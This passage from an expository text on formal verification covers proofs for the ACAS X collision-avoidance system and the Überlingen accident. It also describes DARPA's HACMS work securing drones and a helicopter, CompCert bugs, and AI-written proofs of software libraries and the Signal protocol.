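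After a series of mid-air collisions, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided in the 1970s to develop the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, track nearby aircraft and, when one comes too close, instruct the pilot by voice and on a display to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), ACAS X keeps TCAS's surveillance equipment but replaces its rule-based logic with a policy computed by optimisation. ACAS Xa is the version for aircraft with a pilot on board, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) lists published performance standards for it. ACAS Xu, for drones, adds horizontal advice. The proofs described here deal with vertical advice, and the researchers compared them with versions the FAA was still developing.

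The proof must rule out a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. This means the other aircraft (the intruder) must never enter a cylinder 1,000 ft across and 200 ft tall, centered on the pilot's own aircraft.

ACAS X chooses its advice using a large table of scores. The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process and had a computer score each possible advisory in each listed situation. A near collision lowers the score by a large amount. Issuing any advisory also lowers it slightly, because pilots who hear too many alarms may start to ignore them. In flight, the system estimates where both aircraft are, interpolates between the nearest entries and picks the advisory with the highest score. These scores are averages over possible futures, so even the highest-scoring advisory does not rule out a near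 collision.

The table defines 29,212,664 interpolation regions in a space of five dimensions, too many to verify directly. (Engineers have also proposed compressing it into neural networks, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes, and those need verification methods of their own.)

### Safe regions

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, first worked out, for each advisory, the intruder positions from which no near collision follows if the pilot obeys. They proved this "safe region" correct, and only then looked up what the table advises in particular situations. The proof is about how aircraft move, so it remains valid when the FAA replaces the table.

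Suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same height, and one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s). The ACAS X designers assume that the pilot reacts within 5 s and then accelerates upwards at g/4 (about 8 ft/s²) or more. If the aircraft stays level for the full 5 s and then accelerates at g/4, it takes 3.11 s to reach 25 ft/s and gains 39 ft. Climbing another 61 ft, to be 100 ft above the intruder, takes 2.45 s, which brings the total to about 10.6 s. At a closing speed of 1,000 knots, the two aircraft cover 17,800 ft in that time, so the advisory has to come when they are at least 18,300 ft (3 nautical miles) apart.

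This calculation has the pilot climbing as slowly as the advisory permits. Any stronger response puts the aircraft higher at every moment, so an intruder that is safely below the slowest climb is safely below all the others. The depot robot's proof used the same shortcut when it covered every braking value by checking the weakest. With r for the horizontal distance to the intruder and h for the intruder's height relative to the pilot's own aircraft, both at the start, the safe region for a climb is:

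∀t (|r − r(t)| > 500 ∨ h − h(t) < −100)

In words, at every future time t, the intruder is either more than 500 ft horizontally from the point (r(t), h(t)) that the slowest climb has reached, or more than 100 ft below it.

The theorem that includes the reaction delay is stricter than the worked example. During those 5 s, the pilot may accelerate downwards, typically at up to g/2, rather than stay level. In the worst case, the aircraft drops about 600 ft before it begins to climb, and needs about 45 s to get 100 ft above the intruder. At 1,000 knots, covering every possible pilot therefore requires a warning at more than 12 nautical miles, whereas a typical encounter starts within 7. The researchers concede that such a dive may be unrealistic.

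Everything so far depends on the intruder staying level. If it is also climbing at 1,500 ft/min by the time the first aircraft reaches that rate, the vertical gap is less than 39 ft and stops growing. The aircraft would then pass each other well inside the forbidden cylinder, even though the first pilot did exactly as told.

### Reading the theorem

A hybrid system is a model that combines discrete decisions with continuous physical motion. Here the decisions are the advisories and the pilot's choices of acceleration. Differential dynamic logic is a language for stating and proving claims about such systems, and the researchers checked their proofs with its theorem prover, KeYmaera X, and an earlier version of the same tool. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, give the ACAS X theorem in a short form, with L for the safe region:

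(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

| Symbol | How to read it |
|---|---|
| init | the constants make sense, for example the closing speed is not negative |
| ∧ | and |
| L | the intruder is in the safe region for the current advisory |
| → | if the left side holds, then so does the right |
| [ … ] | after every possible run of the program in the brackets |
| advisory; ?L | choose any new advisory, then continue only if it passes the safe-region test |
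| ∪ skip | or keep the old advisory |
| acc | the pilot picks an acceleration |
| motion | both aircraft fly on for any length of time |
| * | repeat all this any number of times |
| nocol | there is no near mid-air collision |

In words, the theorem is that if the constants make sense and the intruder starts in the safe region, there is no near mid-air collision, however often the system issues a new advisory that passes the test, whatever acceleration the pilot picks, and however long the aircraft fly. Because "motion" may stop at any instant, this holds throughout the flight, not only at its end.

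The word "motion" stands for differential equations. For the advisory to climb at 25 ft/s they are:

r′ = −s, h′ = −v, v′ = a & (v ≥ 25 ∨ a ≥ g/4)

A prime means "rate of change". The horizontal distance r shrinks at the closing speed s, the intruder's relative height h falls as the pilot's own aircraft climbs at rate v, and v changes with the acceleration a. The part after "&" requires that, at every moment of the flight, the pilot is either already climbing at 25 ft/s or accelerating towards that rate at g/4 or more. The model excludes any run in which the pilot does neither, so the brackets do not cover it.

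The proof assumes that L holds at the start and shows that it still holds after each round. A new advisory must pass the test for L, and a pilot who obeys an advisory stays on or above the path of the slowest permitted climb, so the intruder remains in the safe region. Whenever L holds, the intruder is outside the cylinder.

Another proof reduces three dimensions to two. If both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, any encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a narrower cylinder. For example, an intruder whose track passes 300 ft to the side is within 500 ft only while it is within √(500² − 300²), or 400 ft, of the closest point on that track. If it passes more than 500 ft to the side, no near collision is possible.

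The theorem covers many known unknowns, including the strength of the pilot's response, the number of later advisories and, in the delayed version, what the pilot does before reacting. It also assumes that there is exactly one intruder aircraft and that its speed, heading and vertical speed stay constant. The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions weaken the guarantee and say they needed them to make the proof feasible.

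### Where the table and the theorem disagreed

In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues checked a July 2014 version of the table in 4,461,600 head-on situations, assuming that the pilot reacts at once. In 44,306 of them, about 1 per cent, the table's advice did not meet the conditions of the theorem. A different advisory would have met the conditions in 32,782 of these cases, and no advisory would have met them in the other 11,524.

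In one case the advisory seems to cause the near collision. The aircraft are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 200 ft/s, so they will pass after 20 s. The intruder is 600 ft higher and descending at 1,500 ft/min, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 1,980 ft/min. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft cross altitudes while still far apart horizontally and pass with 560 ft between them vertically. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who promptly levels off at g/4 gains only 68 ft more, and the intruder passes about 30 ft overhead. Here the theorem confirmed a fault that the ACAS X team had found independently by simulation and was already correcting.

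The developers objected to how the researchers counted conflicts. ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory, to avoid disturbing the pilot, and strengthens or reverses it if the danger grows. The first advisory then fails a test of whether it would be safe if the pilot followed it forever. In a longer study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore verified a second kind of region, for "safeable" advisories, which are those that are safe or that a later advisory can still make safe. They then checked all 648 billion situations scored in the next version of the table, which took about eight days on a 480-core cluster.

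| Test | Situations checked | Advice failed, another advisory would pass | No advisory would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015: safe if followed forever, head-on only | 4,461,600 | 32,782 | 11,524 |
| 2016: safe if followed forever | about 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 10.4 to 13.5 billion |
| 2016: safe or correctable later | 648 billion | 32 to 899 million | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

The ranges come from 16 combinations of assumptions about how late pilots react and how hard they may accelerate. On the more lenient test, between 0.005 and 0.14 per cent of the table's advice was worse than an available alternative. The researchers call these cases points of no return. In one, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 ft apart horizontally and 300 ft vertically, and closing slowly. An immediate climb could prevent a near collision, but the table's advice is to keep descending, after which even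 the strongest later advisory cannot prevent one.

When pilots had almost no freedom to accelerate before reacting, the number of failures on the lenient test fell from 266 million to 32 million as the assumed reaction time grew from 0 to 5 s. This doesn't mean the table works better with slower pilots. A situation counts as a failure only if some other advisory would pass, and slower pilots leave fewer alternatives. Some failures are also not dangerous, because the regions are cautious and exclude some safe situations. But the comparison covered only the table's own grid points and assumed perfect knowledge of where both aircraft are, while real aircraft are nearly always between grid points and have imperfect sensors. The researchers therefore call this part a thorough test of ACAS X, not a verification. They proved that the regions are safe but did not prove that ACAS X stays within them.

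Even so, the comparison has an advantage over checking the designers' Markov model, as von Essen and Giannakopoulou did in 2014. If the designers' model misrepresents how aircraft move, an analysis of it will contain the same error. Jeannin and colleagues built their model separately and used continuous motion, so a mistake would have to occur in both models to go unnoticed.

### An intruder that makes its own decisions

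The assumption that the intruder flies straight on is the most likely to fail in practice, because the intruder's pilot is also trying to avoid a collision. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) replaced this assumption by treating the encounter as a hybrid game, a hybrid system in which two players make independent choices. They proved that the pilot avoiding the intruder has a winning strategy, a way to choose accelerations that prevents a near collision whatever the intruder does within its limits.

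In the basic game with a climbing or descending intruder, a round goes as follows:

1. ACAS X issues any advisory that passes the safe-region test.
2. The pilot picks an acceleration.
3. The intruder picks an acceleration between −c and c, and may change it any number of times before the pilot can respond.

The third step favours the intruder because ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the pilot has to plan for the worst case. In the winning strategy for a climb, the pilot accelerates upward at g/4 + c until the aircraft is gaining height on the intruder at the advised rate, and at c from then on. Even if the intruder accelerates upward at its maximum, c, the aircraft's acceleration exceeds the intruder's by at least g/4 during the first phase. The aircraft therefore gains height on the intruder at least as fast as it would on a level one, and the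 earlier safe region still applies if heights and climb rates are measured relative to the intruder.

In the earlier example, the intruder spoiled the manoeuvre by climbing too. If the intruder accelerates at g/4, the pilot now has to accelerate at g/2. The pilot then gains the 100 ft about 5.6 s after starting to climb, as before.

The intruder's vertical acceleration was previously assumed to be zero but can now be anything from −c to c, which makes it a known unknown. As with the braking range, the cause of the acceleration does not matter as long as it stays within that range.

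That proviso still bounds c, because the strategy requires an aircraft that can accelerate at g/4 + c. If the aircraft's limit is g/2, c can be at most g/4. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that no strategy can guarantee escape from an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable. A separate theorem allows the intruder to vary the closing speed between zero and a stated maximum, by turning or speeding up, but not to turn round and give chase. No theorem in the paper covers an intruder that both turns and climbs in the same encounter, and all of them assume a single intruder.

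The game allows for an unpredictable pilot in the other aircraft, but it also requires more of the pilot who receives the advisory. Jeannin and colleagues proved that every response in line with the advisory is safe, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues proved that at least one is, and the pilot has to find it. They acknowledge that the stronger claim would fail for a pilot who does not pay attention. Their strategy has no reaction delay, and the basic model limits acceleration but not climb rate. The strategy can require a pilot to keep accelerating at g/4 for 10 s, which would add about 4,800 ft/min to the climb rate, nearly twice the highest rate that ACAS X ever advises.

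Some of the later models are less demanding. The pilot starts with an estimate of how hard the intruder will accelerate and revises it if the intruder accelerates harder. The paper suggests that the aircraft could detect this, agree on a limit or announce one. Engineers can derive a runtime monitor from this kind of proof to do the detecting.

Giving the intruder more freedom made the basic proofs only moderately longer, from 163 steps for an intruder that flies straight to 196 for one that climbs and 242 for one that varies the closing speed. Proofs that allowed for later advisories were much harder, taking 3,402 steps when the intruder did not manoeuvre and 2,782 when it did. The second was shorter because the authors had learned from the first.

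### Reusing a proof after a change

Proofs of this size take a lot of work to repeat whenever the design changes, as the ACAS X researchers had already found. Their definition of the safe region used "for every future time t", which is convenient for proving the theorem but too slow to evaluate 648 billion times or in a real aircraft. They wrote a second version that replaces the "for every" with ordinary inequalities for separate cases, and proved the two equivalent. The equivalence holds only if the conditions in "init" are met, and the existing rule for exchanging equivalent formulas did not allow for conditions, so they transferred the safety theorem to the faster version by hand, which took over 200 proof commands.

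Prebet and Platzer reduced this to 16. Their method relies on refinement, a relation between two programs in which the first can reach only states that the second can also reach. If the second never leads to a near collision, neither does the first. They extended the prover so that it can replace one small part of a program, and the user has to prove only that the necessary conditions hold there. This was easy here because "init" mostly concerns constants, which don't change during the flight.

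The same method can remove the assumption, made in some proofs, that a controller detects the exact moment a vehicle reaches a limit. Real controllers check at intervals. Prebet and Platzer show how to turn such a proof into one for a controller that checks at least every T seconds and keeps a correspondingly larger margin.

Refinement transfers a proof only to a system that adds no behaviour to the original. If an intruder has more freedom than the original model allowed, refinement alone is not enough and new proof work is needed.

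### Überlingen: when a crew does not follow the advice

All these theorems assume that the pilot who receives an advisory follows it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M of Bashkirian Airlines, bound for Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft of DHL, bound for Brussels, were both at 36,000 ft and on converging courses near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account of the accident, gives the sequence to the second:

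| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft |

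All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that TCAS said "climb", and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller was working alone at two radar screens, with the conflict-alert display and the main telephone system out of service for maintenance. The German accident investigators named two immediate causes in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004): the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the TCAS advisory. They also found the international and national rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual gave priority to the controller's instructions, while the Boeing's crew had learned to follow TCAS first.

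The aircraft at Überlingen collided even though their advisories were compatible. Lygeros and Lynch had earlier proved a minimum vertical separation for TCAS on the assumption that one aircraft receives advice to climb and the other to descend, and that assumption held at Überlingen.

The Tupolev's descent violates the condition after "&" in the ACAS X theorem, so the run is outside the model. For the Boeing, the Tupolev was an intruder that changed its vertical speed, and the constant-velocity theorem assumes that intruders don't. The hybrid game allows for such an intruder but requires the Boeing's pilot to accelerate more than the intruder does.

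Even the crew that obeyed TCAS responded more slowly than the later theorems assume. According to the BFU, the Boeing took about 14 s from the advisory to reach a descent of 1,500 ft/min. With a 5 s delay and an acceleration of g/4, it would have taken 8.1 s. The flight recorder showed the vertical acceleration falling from about 1.0 g to 0.9 g, a change of 0.1 g rather than 0.25 g. The FAA nonetheless describes this crew's reaction as the standard one.

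The designers of TCAS had written down the response they expected from pilots, so a pilot who disobeys was a known unknown. Verifiers could model disobedience by letting the pilot accelerate in any direction throughout the encounter, but hardly any advisory would then pass the test in a close encounter. Aviation authorities instead tried to make pilots respond as the designers had assumed. According to Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, a page on a website for pilots, the International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees that pilots should follow TCAS over air traffic control. But a crew that follows TCAS as gently as the Boeing's did would still break the theorem's assumption about acceleration.

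## Drones and a helicopter under attack: which vulnerabilities proof removes

Nobody at Überlingen wanted the collision-avoidance system to fail, but a hacker who wants to seize a drone looks for exactly the circumstances its designers left out. Low probabilities then offer little protection, because a fault that would occur by chance once in a million flights can occur on every flight once somebody knows how to cause it.

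The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to find out how much proof could do against such an opponent. The computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who is not related to Michael Fisher, ran it at the start. Attacks on cars had already shown the danger. *The HACMS program* (Kathleen Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) recounts how Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage found four ways to replace all the software in a car without touching it. In 2015, two other researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a highway and disabled its transmission, which led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

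### What the attackers could do

A threat model lists what the designers assume an attacker can do, and it serves as the environment model in a security proof. The HACMS attackers had no physical access to the aircraft, but they knew everything about it, including the design process, the architecture and all the source code. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can launch them against many vehicles at once. To limit the work, the programme assumed the hardware was correct. It also dealt only with software mistakes, which are one of many sources of security problems.

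Giving the attackers full knowledge made the results stronger, because a defence that works against someone who has read the source code also works against someone who hasn't. Assuming the weakest brakes strengthened the results for the depot robot in the same way.

*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, sets out two further assumptions that the aircraft engineers made. First, an authorised user may order anything, including a crash, because nobody can say in advance what a military operator might need to do. There is therefore no straightforward defence against an attacker who takes over that user's identity. Second, an attacker can always jam the radio link or flood it with messages, so the engineers could not guarantee that commands would arrive. They required the aircraft to reject unauthorised commands and to follow a set procedure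 if it lost contact.

The work covered two aircraft, a small quadcopter built from commercially available parts and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA hired professional penetration testers to attack both before anyone improved them. After six weeks with the documentation and code, the testers could connect to the quadcopter in flight, shut out its operator and fly it themselves. Kathleen Fisher and her co-authors were not surprised, since the manufacturer had probably cared more about making sure someone could always control the drone than about keeping strangers out.

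The helicopter withstood the attack for less than an hour because components from other suppliers had configuration and memory errors. The attackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by developers of the seL4 microkernel.

### Closing off whole classes of attack

Many break-ins start with a memory error. If a program sets aside 64 bytes for an incoming message and never checks the message's length, a longer message overwrites neighbouring memory, and a carefully constructed one can change what the program does next. C, the usual language for this kind of software, allows such errors.

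The team rewrote the quadcopter's flight software in Ivory, a language from the company Galois that produces C code but leaves out the C features that cause memory errors. For example, arrays have a fixed length, and programs cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses. The language's type system enforces these rules, so the program is memory-safe whatever messages it receives. This rules out even attacks that nobody has invented yet, if they depend on a memory error. A software patch, by contrast, fixes a weakness only after somebody has found it.

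The team also proved that the quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication. A drone that discarded every message would meet that requirement, so they also proved that every valid message that reaches the drone eventually has its effect on the motor controller. This second proof does not cover jamming, which stops messages from reaching the drone.

The helicopter posed a further problem because several ground stations with different levels of authority can communicate with it. One might be allowed to set its route and another only to operate its camera. The engineers modelled the protocol in AGREE, a tool for assume-guarantee reasoning, and verified that the helicopter never acts on a command from a station with too little authority. AGREE assumes that each part of the system meets its contract, so engineers have to establish this by other means, such as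 model checking or testing.

Nobody can rewrite all the software on a real aircraft, so the team also needed a way to live with software it did not trust. It used seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and other resources. seL4 can divide a computer into partitions that communicate only through channels the designer has set up. Its developers proved several properties:

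- **Functional correctness:** the kernel's code never does anything its specification does not predict.
- **Authority confinement:** no component ever gains more rights than the access policy gives it.
- **Integrity:** no component can change data that the policy does not allow it to change.
- **Confidentiality:** no component can learn about another without permission.

If component A has only the right to send messages to component B, then A can affect only itself, B's message buffer and the state of B's receiving thread. This holds for any program running in A, including one written by an attacker.

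In the quadcopter, the camera software, its drivers and the Wi-Fi link shared a partition with an ordinary Linux system. A separate component held the cryptographic keys and checked each command, and only it could pass commands on towards the flight computer. An attacker who took over the Linux partition could not read the keys or bypass the check, provided the checking component worked correctly and nobody could break the cryptography.

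The last countermeasure was a geofence, a runtime monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. The team proved the helicopter's geofencing software functionally correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. The geofence works whatever the reason an aircraft is heading for the boundary, including software errors that nobody has found.

### Three rounds of attacks

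HACMS had three phases of 18 months, and the attack team returned at the end of each. In the first phase, the researchers rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. It could hold its altitude and direction, but its satellite navigation was only about 80 per cent complete. The attackers had all the source code and six weeks to try to disrupt the drone wirelessly, and they failed. A DARPA security expert said it was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

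In the second phase, the researchers deliberately added weak software. They gave the quadcopter a second computer, like the helicopter's, and installed the Linux partition with its camera software. This time the attackers also received root access to that partition, giving them full administrator rights there. After six weeks, they had not broken out of it or disrupted the flight of either vehicle. In one test, they destroyed the camera application from inside the partition while the quadcopter was in the air, and the drone kept flying. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

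The third phase covered attacks by malicious insiders and suppliers. In February 2017, the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew a route around nearby hills. During the flight, a virus from a USB stick and rogue camera software attacked the mission computer. The virus simulated an attack by a maintenance worker, and the camera software simulated one by a dishonest supplier. The camera software tried to divert the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter stayed on course and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

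The trials could expose gaps in the proofs, because a proof starts from a model and the attack team, working on the actual software, could have found a feature that the model lacked. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives this as one reason for the trials. But one team spent a few weeks on each version and kept to the threat model, so the trials could not reveal weaknesses in the hardware. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and reported finding no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components.

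Much of the helicopter's software had no proof. Its flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system, because the computer's hardware required it. The team considered this acceptable because the mission computer, which ran seL4, shielded the flight computer from the outside world. The networking software was ordinary C code. The overall argument that the aircraft was secure remained informal, although the seL4 developers thought a complete theorem was feasible.

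### Removed, contained or left out

| Vulnerability | What HACMS did about it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in the rewritten software | Used the Ivory language | Removed by proof |
| Malformed or unauthenticated commands | Proved that the drone discards them | Removed by proof, if the cryptography holds |
| Commands from a station with too little authority | Verified the protocol design with AGREE | Removed from the design by proof |
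| Flaws in Linux, camera software or drivers | Ran them in a separate seL4 partition | Contained by isolation |
| Malicious software from a supplier or insider | Added the partition and the geofence | Contained by isolation |
| Jamming or flooding of the radio link | Specified what to do without contact | Outside the proof |
| Timing channels | Left them to other methods | Outside the proof |
| Hardware faults and physical tampering | Excluded them from the threat model | Outside the proof |
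| Stolen credentials | Let the aircraft obey any authorised user | Outside the proof |
| False sensor data | Checked the data from the camera partition | Outside the proof |

seL4's confidentiality proof covers what a component can read and some hidden channels through the kernel's memory, but not timing channels, which leak information through how long something takes. For example, one program might work out part of a secret key from small delays in another.

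False sensor data is the hardest vulnerability to deal with in an autonomous aircraft. According to the seL4 developers, the worst an attacker in the helicopter's camera partition could do was send incorrect data to the mission software. That software checks the data, but it can't catch all false data that looks plausible. Similarly, if the aircraft's position estimate is wrong, a correct geofence will keep it inside the wrong area. The rescue robot's agent had the same problem when its beliefs were false.

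The team thought of the items outside the proof, so these are not unknown unknowns. They aren't strictly known unknowns either, because the security theorems leave them out instead of representing them. A buyer who knows about these exclusions can deal with them separately, by guarding credentials or fitting a second navigation system.

### Bugs in a verified compiler

CompCert and seL4 were the two projects that persuaded DARPA to fund HACMS. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Xavier Leroy at INRIA, the French computer science institute, proved that CompCert's translation preserves the meaning of the C program. This matters because a compiler error can put a fault into a correctly written program.

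In 2011, the computer scientist John Regehr reported that Csmith, a tool that uses random methods to stress-test compilers, had found 325 bugs in various C compilers, including CompCert. The errors in CompCert were in the front end, which first reads the source code, and in the model of the hardware. The original proof covered neither and assumed that both were right.

The proof had still achieved a lot. Regehr's group found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested, where the compiler analyses and rearranges code, but found none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. Leroy's project later repaired and verified the front end. Random testing had found the false assumptions quickly, as it did for Winikoff's rubbish-collecting robot, because it ran the actual program and did not rely on the proof's assumptions.

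The seL4 developers dealt with this kind of risk by proving that the kernel's machine code for one family of ARM processors behaves as its C code does. For those processors, they no longer have to assume that the compiler is correct.

### Valid commands that do harm

A command can be well-formed, carry valid credentials and still wreck a drone. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examines such commands in MAVLink, a protocol with over 300 commands that many small drones use. A drone may accept an order to open its parachute while it is climbing, or a control setting that is within the permitted range but dangerous in combination with others. It may also mishandle a route that contains more waypoints than the ground station announced, and later fly part of an old mission.

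seL4 does nothing to stop these attacks, because the commands travel along the channel the designers built for them. Amorim and colleagues write that HACMS did not consider this problem. That is a little unfair, since Cofer and colleagues explicitly chose to treat every authorised command as legitimate. But the choice looks less comfortable if the attacker is a disgruntled employee or has taken over the ground station.

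The 2025 study adds DATUM, a runtime monitor that checks each command against rules about order, values and the drone's state. On its own, DATUM can be bypassed by an attacker who has taken over the drone's network software. The study therefore uses seL4 to put the network software in one partition and the monitor and flight software in another, so that every command has to pass through the monitor. This defends against an attacker who controls both the ground station and the drone's network software.

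They tested the design in simulation with two widely used autopilot programs, ArduPilot and PX4. The monitor detected all three kinds of attack and delayed each message by about a quarter of a millisecond. Isolation slowed PX4 more, raising its delay from 1.0 to 6.7 milliseconds, partly because the partitions exchanged data in a simple way. The researchers report that the drones remained reliably controllable.

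Like any monitor, DATUM catches only what somebody has written a rule against, and the researchers knew all three attacks in advance. Rules can also forbid useful actions. According to the study, a skilled operator might break a rule by opening a parachute to slow a drone and avoid a head-on crash. HACMS left operators this freedom by treating all their commands as legitimate, and no formula can determine in general whether the freedom is worth the risk.

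### What seL4 cost

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code, and its correctness proof has about 480,000 lines. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and another nine improving their tools. CompCert took three person-years in all.

Kathleen Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The first is that one sentence can define a correct compiler (its output must do what the source code does) but not a correct microkernel. The second is that CompCert has more than ten separate stages, each with its own proof, whereas the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

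At that price, verifying everything on a helicopter was impractical. The HACMS researchers advised others to verify only the parts on which security depends, and to write new software together with its proof. With existing software, verifiers first have to work out from the code and documentation what it is supposed to do. Formal-methods experts were also scarce, with a 2006 study estimating that there were fewer than 5,000 worldwide.

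Because the partitions contained faults, the HACMS approach shared the cost of one expensive proof across many systems. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. The seL4 developers argue that building secure systems this way can now cost less than traditional testing.

### Claude and 123 libraries

AI has since made proofs much less work to write. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Libraries are collections of ready-made functions that other programs use, for example to compress data. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods.

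The two companies avoided the question of what each library should do by reusing tests that already existed. Many open-source projects have a fuzz test, a small program that feeds a library random data to see whether it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the pipeline turns such a test into a theorem. It compiles the library and the test into a single program, with added checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. The theorem then has this form:

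For every input smaller than 64 MB and every modelled response from the operating system, the program ends normally, with no memory violation and no failed check.

A random test tries some of these inputs, while the proof covers them all. Some of the tests also check that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, so the proof covers that too. Claude writes the proof in the language of the theorem prover Rocq, which checks it, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

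Claude did this for 239 tests. The proofs total about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of some 18,000 machine instructions, according to the Russian news site OpenNET (2026, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*). Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing would be unlikely to reach. It repaired the library each time and proved the theorem for the repaired version. Removing what a program does can also stop it from crashing, so the pipeline penalised changes to the code and logged them for people to audit.

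These proofs require computing instead of years of expert work, and one of the project's next aims is to reduce the amount of text Claude has to generate. But the proofs show only that a test never fails, which is a weaker result than seL4's proof that the kernel does what a full specification says.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a more closely comparable project on xv6, a small operating system. AI agents helped write about 1.6 million lines of proof for a kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The human researchers still had to lay out the plan and help design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

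The library proofs depend on three things that people have to get right or trust: the test and the theorem's wording, the models of the processor and operating system, and the Rocq checker. The models cover only single-threaded programs on RISC-V, a processor design that is simpler to model than the x86 design used in most PCs and in the helicopter's original mission computer. That limit may not last long, because on 30 October 2026 Leip announced the first published proof of this end-to-end kind for a 64-bit x86 program on Linux, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

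The tests themselves are a bigger problem, as Lim and colleagues argue. A library's environment is the programs that call it, and a fuzz test usually represents only one of them, which makes the same calls in the same order every time. As an example, they wrote a small library that reads data in chunks. Its test opens the input as a stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it, and a proof can establish that this never goes wrong for any input up to 64 MB. But if a program opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes and then another 40, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof doesn't cover this because the test reads only once, just as the depot robot's proof didn't cover a falling crate.

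They then examined 29 of the verified libraries and found that the tests used, on average, 22.1 per cent of the functions each library offers to other programs. The figure was 58 per cent for the compression library zlib and below 5 per cent for several others. Lim and colleagues used AI agents to build broader tests, which make any sequence of calls the library's rules allow and reach 89.3 per cent of the functions on average. Nobody has proved these broader tests yet, and the proofs will be harder. For the small example, a prover would have to show that the reading position never passes the end of the data after any number of calls, which is where the faulty version fails.

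Proofs that take less effort to produce can also replace some of the assumptions HACMS had to make. HACMS assumed that its cryptography was secure, but *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind proved key security properties of the Signal messaging protocol, including authentication, for the unmodified machine code of its main implementation. A computer can check the proofs, which are about 6.5 million lines long. They rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, more than twice the length of seL4's C code, and no proof checker can establish whether those lines match the real world.

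## An aircraft steered by a camera: when nobody can write the specification

People were able to write the long specifications behind the Signal proofs, but nobody knows how to write the most important part of a specification for software that acts on camera images. Researchers often use Boeing's experimental taxiing system as a test case. A camera on the aircraft photographs the ground ahead, and a neural network named TaxiNet estimates how many metres the aircraft is from the centre line and how many degrees its heading is off. A controller uses these estimates to steer. The requirement that the aircraft stays on the taxiway is easy to state, but a proof also needs a description of the images the camera might produce.

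A neural network is a large formula whose constants are learned from examples instead of chosen by a programmer. This alone does not rule out a proof, as work on networks with simpler inputs has shown.

### Networks with five inputs

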